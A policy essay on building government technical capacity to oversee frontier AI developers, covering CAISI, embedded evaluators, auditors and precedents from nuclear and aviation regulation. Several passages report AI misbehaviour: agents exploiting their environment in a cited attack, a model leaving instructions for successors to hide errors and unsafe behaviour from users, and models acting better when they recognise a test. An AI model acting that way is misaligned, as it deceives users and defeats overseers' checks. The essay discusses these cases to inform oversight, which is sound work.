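CAISI was already in trouble when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June 2026. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials had only then realised where he used to work. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous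 weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced Burns. CAISI appears to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. Yet Transformer found these tests had little influence on the decision. It describes a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

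A technical adviser could have warned that an order aimed at foreign nationals would cut off Americans too. Someone may have done so, and officials may have decided to go ahead anyway. The warnings about jailbreaks had come from Amazon and other companies, so officials were relying on businesses for evidence that their own testers could have checked. Because CAISI did not publish its results, nobody outside government could tell whether nearly three weeks without the models was a reasonable precaution.

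CAISI's position did not improve afterwards. In July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, a new programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that Fall resigned the same month, after about three months in the job. The administration gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had also asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office.

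### The EU has more power

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of frontier models under the EU's AI Act. The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

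The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and some worked on promoting AI. So it probably has fewer people who can test a frontier model than the UK AISI does, though a panel of independent scientists can warn it about dangerous models. Its strongest powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether it has enough expertise.

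Britain has many AI experts, but they cannot give orders. The EU can, though it probably has fewer experts. The US Commerce Department has both experts and the power to give orders, but its experts were only marginally involved when it used that power in June.

### Do experts matter if nobody has to listen?

Critics can point to cases in which testing changed little. Testers reportedly could not determine whether Astra was safe, but they could not stop OpenAI from releasing it. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said the UK AISI's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether the voluntary approach should be reviewed, according to the debate published by Westminster Brief.

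The Grok example is weaker than it looks, because the UK AISI concentrates on security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A body with legal power but the same narrow focus might have missed the images too. A more serious problem with voluntary testing is that developers can withdraw access, which gives testers a reason to avoid embarrassing them. The Mint column argues that the institute should get real authority, since there is little point in monitoring a dangerous technology if you can't stop it from being built.

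Testers can have some influence without legal power. Developers fix some flaws voluntarily, and other agencies can act on what testers find. The UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps protect the country from cyberattacks, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has had fewer such opportunities for influence.

An agency that has power but doesn't understand a model may ban it for a bad reason or, under a law like Amodei's, fail to object in time. Good regulation therefore requires experts, though they are not sufficient, and the case for hiring them is strongest when a law obliges somebody to act on their findings.

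### Can a president silence the experts?

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president may dismiss the leaders of independent agencies without giving a reason. For nearly a hundred years, Congress had been able to require good cause for such dismissals. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its long history of independence, which no AI agency could claim. Mukunda concludes that building a non-partisan agency guided by expertise is now functionally impossible.

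That goes too far, although the ruling does prevent Congress from using one popular design, an AI commission whose members a president could remove only for misconduct or neglect. The ruling did not cause CAISI's troubles. CAISI is part of a government department and never had that protection, and the White House removed Burns more than two months before the decision. Even without the ruling, the president could dismiss the head of the department proposed in Sanders and Casar's bill.

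A second change affects lower-ranking officials. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed a rule, Schedule Policy/Career, that lets the administration remove dismissal protections from about 50,000 career civil servants in jobs that influence policy. Opponents are challenging it in court. Mukunda warns that a technical employee could be fired for reporting that a favoured company's model was unsafe. It is unclear whether the rule would cover someone who only runs tests. A manager who decides what to do with the results is a more likely target, and that manager's staff would probably notice the dismissal.

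The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its findings, and it didn't need either change to do so. It can also shape CAISI's work through the goals it sets. Two of the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in March concern spreading American AI at home and abroad. An office that is supposed to promote a product has a reason to judge it leniently, which is partly why some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department.

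Being close to political leaders can help an institute. Some people told the Associated Press that reporting to the White House could bring CAISI more attention and money. Britain is making a similar move. In July 2026 a minister confirmed that the UK AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. This may give its experts more influence, but it will also make it easier for a prime minister to pressure them. An institute's ability to publish results that the politicians it reports to dislike probably matters more than its place in government.

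Congress can still protect that ability after *Slaughter*. It could require CAISI to publish its findings by a deadline, with secret details removed, or to send them to Congress in full. A president could still fire the director, but would find it harder to hide the reason. Congress could also hire more of its own experts at the GAO, which the president does not directly control. These experts could advise and investigate but could not order a company to withdraw a model, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

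## How would a government scientific corps work?

Most existing American programmes, and many proposed ones, hire technologists to help federal agencies use AI. Only a few would hire people to check the companies that make it, as a pause or a licensing law would require.

### The main designs

In 2023 Sitaraman and Eyre of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service and drafted an executive order to create it. The service would belong to the White House budget office and advise any agency that asked, whether for help building AI tools or for help understanding AI well enough to enforce existing laws on lending, employment or competition. They modeled it on the US Digital Service, which the Obama administration set up in 2014 after the botched launch of the government's health insurance website.

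In 2020, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed two institutions, neither of which exists today. The first was a digital service academy, a university modelled on the military academies, whose students would pay no tuition and would owe the government five years of work. The second was a reserve corps whose members would keep their ordinary jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year, the equivalent of one weekend a month and two weeks in the summer.

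The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025 to speed up the use of AI across government, according to *Trump's New Tech Force to Consist of 'Elite Corps of Engineers'* (Johnivan, 2025). It recruits in groups of about 1,000. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, wants to build on it. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) proposes a part-time Tech Force Reserve, beginning with a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. He also suggests a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" programme that would let agencies hire up to 20 specialists outside normal hiring and pay rules.

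Two other plans focus mainly on understanding and testing advanced models. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation would run for the Commerce Department under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Obernolte and Trahan's (2026) draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would write CAISI into law, authorise $100 million a year for it and give it special powers to hire experts. They released the draft in June to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

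| Design | Length of service | Main work | Role in overseeing developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Service | Up to 4 years | Helping agencies use and understand AI | Advice to regulators who ask |
| Digital service academy | 5 years after graduation | Digital work across government | None specified |
| Reserve digital corps | At least 38 days a year | Short projects, advice and teaching | None specified |
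| US Tech Force | 1 to 2 years | Building software and adopting AI | None |
| Tech Force Reserve | Up to 130 days a year | Adopting AI, first at the Pentagon | None |
| Highly Qualified AI Experts | Not specified | Buying and using AI, advising on strategy | Possible, depending on the agency |
| National AI Laboratory | Open-ended | Research, model testing and standards | Tests models but cannot give orders |
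| CAISI under the draft Act | Until the law expires after 3 years | Model testing and licensing of auditors | Can refer cases for prosecution |

Helping an agency use AI and overseeing a developer require different skills. A Tech Force engineer at the Treasury has to know what the Treasury needs and which product would provide it. An inspector overseeing a frontier developer has to provoke a model into misbehaving, read its training records and decide whether the company's evidence is good enough. The engineer also needs a good working relationship with the supplier, while the inspector may have to risk theirs with the developer.

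Headcounts can therefore be misleading. A thousand Tech Force members would be a large addition to the government's technical staff, but they might include nobody who can test a frontier model. Similarly, one section of the draft Act would let the Labor Department hire up to 20 "highly qualified experts" in AI, but they would mainly forecast AI's effects on jobs. The section authorises $6 million over five years, enough for about six people at the top of the ordinary federal pay scale.

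### One pool or posts in every agency?

Sitaraman and Eyre want a central pool because almost every agency will need some AI expertise and few can recruit it alone. A 2020 study found that 64 of 142 non-military agencies had experimented with algorithms. If 200 experts were split among those 64, each agency would get about three, too few to cover machine learning, cybersecurity and biology. A pool can send a whole team wherever one is needed, and a well-known name helps with recruiting. The Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month.

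The case for a pool is even stronger for overseeing developers, because only a handful of frontier companies need watching. Agencies would still need a few experts of their own who know the field they regulate. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, needs someone who understands both AI and medical trials.

Sitaraman and Eyre argue that industry could capture scattered offices more easily than a single pool, because Congress, the press and the public find scattered offices harder to watch. That seems right about lobbyists, but a single office is easier for a president to take over. The US Digital Service had 215 staff in January 2022. Three years later President Trump renamed it the US DOGE Service by executive order and made it the base for Musk's cost-cutting drive. An AI service created by executive order would be just as exposed, so Congress would have to create the pool by law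 for it to outlast a change of president.

### Careers or short tours?

Short tours keep experts' skills current. An expert who left a frontier lab four years ago has never worked on the current generation of models, and a civil servant hired for life could fall much further behind. If the proposed academy's first students started in 2027, they would graduate in 2031, having learned much of their AI from models no longer in use. The academy could supply good general engineers for decades, but it could not help with a pause in the next few years.

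Short terms also waste time, especially on secret work. A top-secret clearance takes about eight months, a third of a two-year term. A corps of 200 would have to replace 100 people a year on two-year terms, compared with 50 on four-year terms, and each departing expert would take away knowledge of how a particular company trains and monitors its models.

Part-time service gives the government access to people who would never leave industry, but not much of their time. It takes almost seven people working 38 days a year to match one full-time employee. Mahmood's limit of 130 days is about half a working year, so two reservists working the maximum could do one full-time job. Reservists would be most useful in an emergency like the attack on Hugging Face, when the government needs many specialists for a few weeks.

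A corps that oversees AI developers probably needs permanent staff who know the companies and run the tests, plus experts who serve terms of about four years. The permanent staff would also need time for research to keep their skills current. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a laboratory that would do basic research alongside urgent testing, partly because good researchers will not join without the chance to do basic research.

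### How much could the government pay?

Mahmood puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can add bonuses, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. A 48 per cent bonus, which needs approval from the government's personnel office, would bring a CAISI scientist on $169,279 to that limit. So CAISI might be able to pay its scientists much more than it advertises, if it had the budget.

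The draft Act would raise the pay limit for CAISI's experts to the vice president's official salary of about $290,000, only about $40,000 more than the existing limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhD graduates often earn about $390,000 at AI companies, twice the ordinary federal cap, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

The draft Act would probably help more with the speed and scale of hiring than with pay. The commerce secretary could appoint scientists and engineers without following the usual rules on recruitment and job grades. The Act would also remove the 15-person limit on a similar power that NIST already has. But CAISI's section of the law would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. This would make the job a poor offer to someone giving up a career in industry, because a researcher hired a year after the law passed would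 be joining an office authorized for only two more years.

Staff at a national laboratory would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could pay more. It could also let them publish. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many top industry researchers have been looking for university posts, despite far lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. But a new centre of this kind takes about 18 months to set up. The Commerce Department's existing one, for cybersecurity, took 17 months from first notice to final contract. Expanding CAISI would be faster, and the government could set up the laboratory afterwards.

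### Who would the experts work for next?

After their two years, Tech Force members may join one of the programme's partner companies, which include OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Google and Meta. This is harmless for someone modernising a benefits website, and probably helps recruitment, but the prospect of a job at OpenAI gives someone testing its models a reason to be lenient.

Sitaraman and Eyre try to prevent capture by keeping technologists away from policy. Under their draft order, the service could give regulators only "neutral technical guidance", and only on request. But guidance is hard to separate from policy. An adviser who tells a regulator that a worrying test result is unreliable has in effect helped decide the case. The rule would also stop advisers from volunteering advice, and officials who wanted to act quickly, as they did over Mythos and Fable in June 2026, might not ask for it.

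Rules on jobs and money would deal with the problem more directly. Federal employees already may not work on a matter that affects a company they are negotiating a job with. After they leave, they may not represent a company before the government on a particular matter they personally handled, but they can still work for it. Congress could require evaluators to wait a year before joining any developer they had tested. Few people would accept a year without income, so the government would have to pay them for that year, which would add about a quarter to the salary cost of a four-year tour.

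Reservists have a worse conflict of interest because they keep their outside jobs. The criminal law on financial conflicts generally applies to part-time federal employees too, although Mahmood proposes the reserve as a way around the rules that make recruits sell their shares. An OpenAI engineer could help the Pentagon with its software but could not reasonably spend 130 days a year inspecting Anthropic, a competitor. Mahmood's reserve is therefore much better suited to agencies that want to use AI than to one that regulates AI companies.

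### What would the experts be allowed to see?

An outside tester traditionally gets a nearly finished model, sends it questions and tasks, and reports on the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes somewhat deeper testing for GPT-5, in which outside groups could use early versions of the model to look for particular abilities, such as deceiving people or carrying out cyberattacks.

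This kind of testing would probably have missed the cause of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had learned during an earlier training run to exploit their surroundings. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons to place evaluators inside the company. A model can do damage while staff use it in-house, long before release. The danger also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge by questioning the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do this work itself, but the events of July support its case.

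Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. They would have nearly the same access as an employee, so they could read training records, examine partly trained models and talk to staff. Amodei and Altman promised such access in September 2026.

OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four outside groups, on November 16. Under the largest one described publicly, six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will check:

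- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including versions of the model saved during training and records of its attempts at tasks. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that arrangement looks more like contract work than oversight.

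Apollo still has less access than an employee would. It can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and can speak only to staff OpenAI chooses, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not because it is embarrassing. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. That right is valuable because readers will at least know which questions Apollo could not answer. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are also a great improvement on the six days that METR and Redwood Research had there after the July attack.

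### Who should employ the embedded evaluators?

Evaluators now work for private firms and nonprofits, and the companies they examine choose them. Anthropic picked Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties. Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, but most of these nonprofits are small.

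In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this was not true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

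Some of the companies' worries are reasonable. For example, an evaluator who learns OpenAI's training methods could later take them to Anthropic. The negotiators have discussed barring people embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, which would be hard on a nonprofit with a few dozen staff.

A government corps could assign a separate team to each company. A permanent team of six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, less than a fifth of a 200-person corps. Federal employees can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets, which might reassure the companies. Some could also have clearance to test whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets. A company could not pick its evaluators or decline to renew their contract.

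Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either way, other staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Government inspectors would face the same reluctance unless the law protected employees who spoke to them, and the draft Act includes whistleblower protection.

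The White House could control government evaluators. Officials who stopped CAISI from publishing could do the same to embedded evaluators. Having both government and nonprofit teams would be safer, because neither a company nor a president could easily silence them all.

### Could private auditors do the job instead?

Obernolte and Trahan would rely mainly on private auditors. A large developer, meaning one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and takes in over $500 million a year, would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would report every six months and would have a right to access unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the auditor would have seven days to report it. CAISI could order extra audits, revoke licences and refer cases to the attorney general.

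Auditing firms can pay industry salaries and expand faster than a government office, and their legal right of access would be much stronger than the access Apollo has by contract. But the company would choose the auditor, and presumably pay it, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. Congress could avoid this by collecting a fee from developers and having CAISI assign the auditors.

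Under the draft, auditors would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that the expected benefits of its models outweigh the risk of a catastrophe, which the draft defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. That judgement is not really technical, because it weighs possible deaths against a product's benefits, and a firm hired by the developer is a poor choice to make it.

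Private auditors would reduce the number of experts the government needs, but it would still need some. Before licensing an auditor, CAISI would have to find every part of the auditor's testing plan adequate, and it would have to revoke the licence if the auditor's methods became obsolete.

### What would 200 people cost?

Suppose the corps had 150 technical experts and 50 support staff, such as lawyers and security officers. The estimate below assumes that support staff earn $120,000 each and that benefits, offices, travel and clearances cost another $75,000 per person.

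The corps would also need chips. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that testing models takes millions of dollars' worth of computing a year, though training a frontier model would cost far more. At the price given earlier, 16 for $500,000, 1,000 H100 chips would cost about $31 million. If servers and networking added 50% to that and the equipment lasted four years, the hardware would cost $11.7 million a year. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour would add $1.2 million a year.

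With 1,000 chips, the corps could finish a training run of 10^24 operations in about a month. That is enough for experiments on small models. A run of 10^26 operations would take nearly eight years, so the corps would have to rely on developers for access to frontier models.

| Pay for each technical expert | All staff costs | Computing | Total per year | Compared with UK AISI's $88 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
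| $169,279 (CAISI's higher grade) | $46 million | $13 million | $59 million | 67% |
| $290,000 (limit in the draft Act) | $65 million | $13 million | $77 million | 88% |
| $500,000 (typical AI company engineer) | $96 million | $13 million | $109 million | 124% |

The $500,000 figure comes from Mahmood, who says the median software engineer in the industry earns more. Paying that much would require a change in the law or an outside laboratory.

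These estimates may be low. UK AISI spends $88 million and reports only that it has more than 100 technical staff, though its budget also covers research grants and perhaps much more computing. On the other hand, the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, employs about 700 people on $130 million a year. At that rate, 200 people would cost only $37 million, but frontier AI researchers cost more to employ than most of its staff.

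CAISI's current appropriation of $10 million would pay for about a sixth of the cheapest version. The $100 million in the draft Act would cover either of the first two versions, with some left over for licensing auditors, but Congress would have to appropriate the money in a separate law. The draft would also let CAISI recover its costs through fees on auditors and large developers. If the six companies in the accord shared the $77 million equally, each would pay about $13 million a year. The chips in a single frontier training cluster cost about $3 billion, nearly 40 times the $77 million, so cost is a weak objection to a corps of this size.

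A better objection is that AI tools may soon do much of the corps's work. They can already run thousands of tests and read more logs than any human team. If the corps needed only half its staff as a result, the second version would save about $32 million a year, enough to more than triple its computing. A new corps should probably keep its budget flexible enough to move money from staff to computing.

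The corps would have to check the AI tools it uses for inspections, and the best ones come from the companies under inspection. UA.News mentions an OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. If the corps used a company's model to inspect that model's successor, it could miss the problems it was looking for. It could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and having people recheck a sample of the results.

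### Should the corps publish, or only advise?

Under Sitaraman and Eyre's plan, the director would report once a year to the president, and the public might never learn what the experts had advised. This arrangement is reasonable for a service that helps agencies choose software, but would be weak for one that tests dangerous models, because a president could ignore the advice without the public knowing.

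The draft Act is only slightly more open. CAISI would publish periodic summaries of what auditors had found across the industry, but it could not publish information that a company had shared with it unless the company agreed, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company. The clause is meant to encourage companies to share information. But if a company voluntarily gave CAISI a model and the testers found it could help make a biological weapon, the government might be unable to use what the company had shared as grounds to block the model's release. Read literally, the clause might also cover information from the audits that the bill makes compulsory, which would defeat the purpose of those audits.

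Congress could keep the protection for trade secrets and drop the ban on regulatory use. It could also require CAISI to publish its conclusions about each model, leaving out technical details that would help an attacker.

Publishing findings does not by itself oblige anyone to act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings do not influence decisions. The mildest remedy would require the company or the responsible official to answer each serious finding in writing by a set deadline. A stronger one would bar the release of a model until they had answered.

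The draft Act would give CAISI's director a legal right to take part in any process the White House convened among agencies on AI policy, and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Mahmood also wants CAISI to have a firmer role among the agencies, so the idea has support on the right. If the director had had these rights in June 2026, he could have shown the officials deciding whether to block Mythos and Fable the test results for both. They could still have ignored him, though they could not easily have claimed to be uninformed.

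## How have other regulators kept technical staff?

American agencies have competed with private employers for scientists for more than a century and have nearly always paid less. Some still built expert staffs that lasted. When those staffs failed, it was usually because the experts depended on the company they were checking, or because nobody had to act on their findings.

### A scientific corps in uniform

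The closest existing equivalent of a standing scientific corps is the US Public Health Service (USPHS) Commissioned Corps, which Congress established in 1889. Its more than 6,000 officers include doctors, veterinarians, scientists and engineers. They wear uniforms and hold naval ranks but carry no weapons. They work at 800 locations in agencies across the government, so one corps supplies many employers, as Sitaraman and Eyre wanted their AI service to do. The government can send them elsewhere in an emergency. HHS, the health department, lists Ebola in West Africa, Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill among their past deployments.

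Officers earn military pay, with a housing allowance and extra pay for doctors. New officers must serve a minimum period, and after 20 years they can retire on a pension worth at least 40 per cent of their basic pay. An officer who has served 12 years therefore has a strong reason to stay for another eight. The pension would give an AI researcher a much weaker reason to stay. A pension of $60,000 a year would take 25 years to equal one year of the $1.5 million salary that Mukunda mentions.

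The USPHS Commissioned Corps has kept its size fairly well. By law it may have up to 8,000 regular officers, and the health secretary sets a target within that limit based on the service's needs. In 2018 the White House proposed cutting the Corps from about 6,500 officers to 4,000, arguing that officers cost more than civilians in the same jobs. Congress did not adopt the proposal, and in 2020 it added a reserve.

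The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), a much smaller programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), trains people to investigate outbreaks. Alexander Langmuir, the CDC's chief epidemiologist, started it in 1951, when the Korean War had made officials fear a biological attack. Young doctors and scientists join for two years and work under permanent CDC staff. Some are also Corps officers. The draft helped recruitment until 1973, because doctors could serve in the EIS instead of the army. Since then the main attraction has been the training, which leads to senior jobs in public health.

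The EIS showed its value in April 1955, when children who had just received the new polio vaccine began to develop polio. Its officers gathered reports from across the country and linked most of the cases to one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. The surgeon general had Cutter's vaccine withdrawn within days of the first reports. In May he briefly halted all polio vaccination while government scientists checked the other manufacturers. Cutter's vaccine paralysed about 200 people and killed 10. The EIS's figures helped officials restart the programme with vaccine from other companies.

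Bernice Eddy, a government scientist at the NIH, had found the problem the year before, when some monkeys she injected with samples of Cutter's vaccine became paralysed. She told her superiors, but the committee that recommended licensing the vaccine never heard about it. The EIS's findings, unlike hers, reached an official who acted on them.

The EIS has little legal power and normally needs a state's invitation to investigate an outbreak there. Its officers' jobs are not very secure either. In February 2025 the Trump administration told first-year officers that it would dismiss them, then reversed the decision within days. In October it sent dismissal notices to EIS officers, then quickly withdrew them.

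### Inspectors at the reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, posts inspectors at the plants. These resident inspectors are the closest precedent for embedded evaluators in AI companies. The NRC began the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each of the roughly 55 operating plants has at least two resident inspectors, so the programme needs at least 110 people.

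Federal rules give the residents access that Apollo lacks at OpenAI. A plant operator must give them free office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. The residents can look wherever they like, but they don't have time to look at everything. According to the inspection manual that the NRC (2026) updated in June, they check small samples, choosing the equipment and activities that pose the greatest risk.

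An inspector who spends years among the same engineers may start to see things their way. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, from March 2025, defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a plant. To protect it, the agency relies partly on contact with people elsewhere:

- A resident spends at least one week a year inspecting another site.
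- A regional manager talks to the residents several times a week and visits one of the plants in their charge every quarter.
- Managers watch each inspector at work once a year if they can, and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual appraisal.

The NRC has also limited how long an inspector can stay at one plant, but the limit makes the job harder to fill. Starting in 1997, the maximum was seven years. In 2024 the agency introduced a more flexible process but left the strict limit in its other guidance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this inconsistency could undermine confidence in the agency and create the appearance of a conflict of interest. In September 2025 the commission raised the maximum to ten years because it kept having trouble filling the posts, according to Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025), the memo recording the decision.

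NRC staff had concluded that other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity, and they may be right. But the commission asked for a later review only of the change's effect on recruitment and retention, so that review might not show whether a tenth year at the same plant makes inspectors lenient.

The commission also opened the job to physical scientists as well as engineers, and promised departing residents up to three years of full-time telework so they would not have to move immediately. It already offered relocation and retention bonuses. NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) sets a four-year minimum tour and includes an anonymous survey for inspectors who leave. The reasons for leaving that they can select include management putting the industry ahead of adequate safety. An AI corps could easily include the same question in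 its own exit survey.

Good access did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Rust-coloured deposits had been visible for at least two years, but the NRC's inspectors had not pursued them. In late 2001 other NRC staff suspected cracks and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but managers let it run until February. The agency's inspector general later found that they did so in large part to spare the owner expense.

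### Can the NRC keep its experts now?

GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a net loss of about 500 staff in the two years to June, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* quotes him as saying that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced staff. The White House wants to cut another 196 full-time posts in fiscal 2027.

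Congress had tried to help with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which let the NRC hire directly, pay more and award larger bonuses. By July 2026 the agency had given $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people, about $18,600 each, and had not used the other two powers. GAO reports that officials were waiting for a reorganisation and a much-delayed planning tool. Special hiring powers like those in the Great American AI Act may therefore achieve little unless somebody in the agency wants to use them and has time to do so.

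The NRC has maintained staffing better in resident posts than in the rest of the agency. Seven resident offices fell below 90 per cent of their planned staffing in 2025, but the NRC says this was an improvement on previous years.

In March 2026 the commission cut its routine inspections, and it expects baseline inspection hours to fall by 38 per cent (NRC, 2026). It justifies the cut by the industry's strong safety record and is keeping the two resident inspectors at each plant. But Nilsen (2026) quotes an NRC employee who said inspectors had found problems the plants had missed, some of them significant. Allison Macfarlane, a former head of the commission, recalled that self-inspections had overlooked safety problems at Fukushima before the 2011 meltdown. A good safety record could mean that a plant needs fewer inspections or that the inspections were working, and the NRC can find out which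 only by reducing them.

### When the manufacturer employs the experts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has avoided much of the hiring problem by letting manufacturers' employees do the work. Under its main programme for large companies, a manufacturer selects some of its own engineers to check designs and certify on the FAA's behalf that the designs meet the rules. The company pays these delegates, and they report to its managers. Under an older system, the FAA appointed each delegate individually, and delegates dealt directly with the agency.

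Delegation saves a lot of public money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw a delegated unit of about 1,500. The FAA delegated more and more of the checking while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, and by November 2016 it had handed over 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans.

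The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House transportation committee's inquiry, published in September 2020, found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Four of Boeing's delegates knew about this, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The transportation department's inspector general found that Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development without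 clearly telling the FAA engineers who were assessing it.

More government engineers would have fixed only part of this. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. But a separate panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and had contributed to an excellent safety record. The committee and the panel could both be right. Delegates know their aircraft better than any outsider and will usually catch ordinary mistakes. They are least reliable when the truth would be expensive for their employer, and the public needs them most in those cases.

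Congress tightened the system with a law in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve a company's choice of delegates, and a manufacturer can face penalties if its managers interfere with them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing's structure still made retaliation possible. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing final airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, but only in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing the rest.

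Frontier AI companies have more freedom than Boeing had, because their own safety teams decide whether a model is safe to release and no agency has to approve their decision. A law that only gave those teams official status would repeat the FAA's mistake. Relying on the private auditors in the Great American AI Act would be safer because they would not be the developer's employees, but the developer would still choose them.

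### Fees that pay for reviewers

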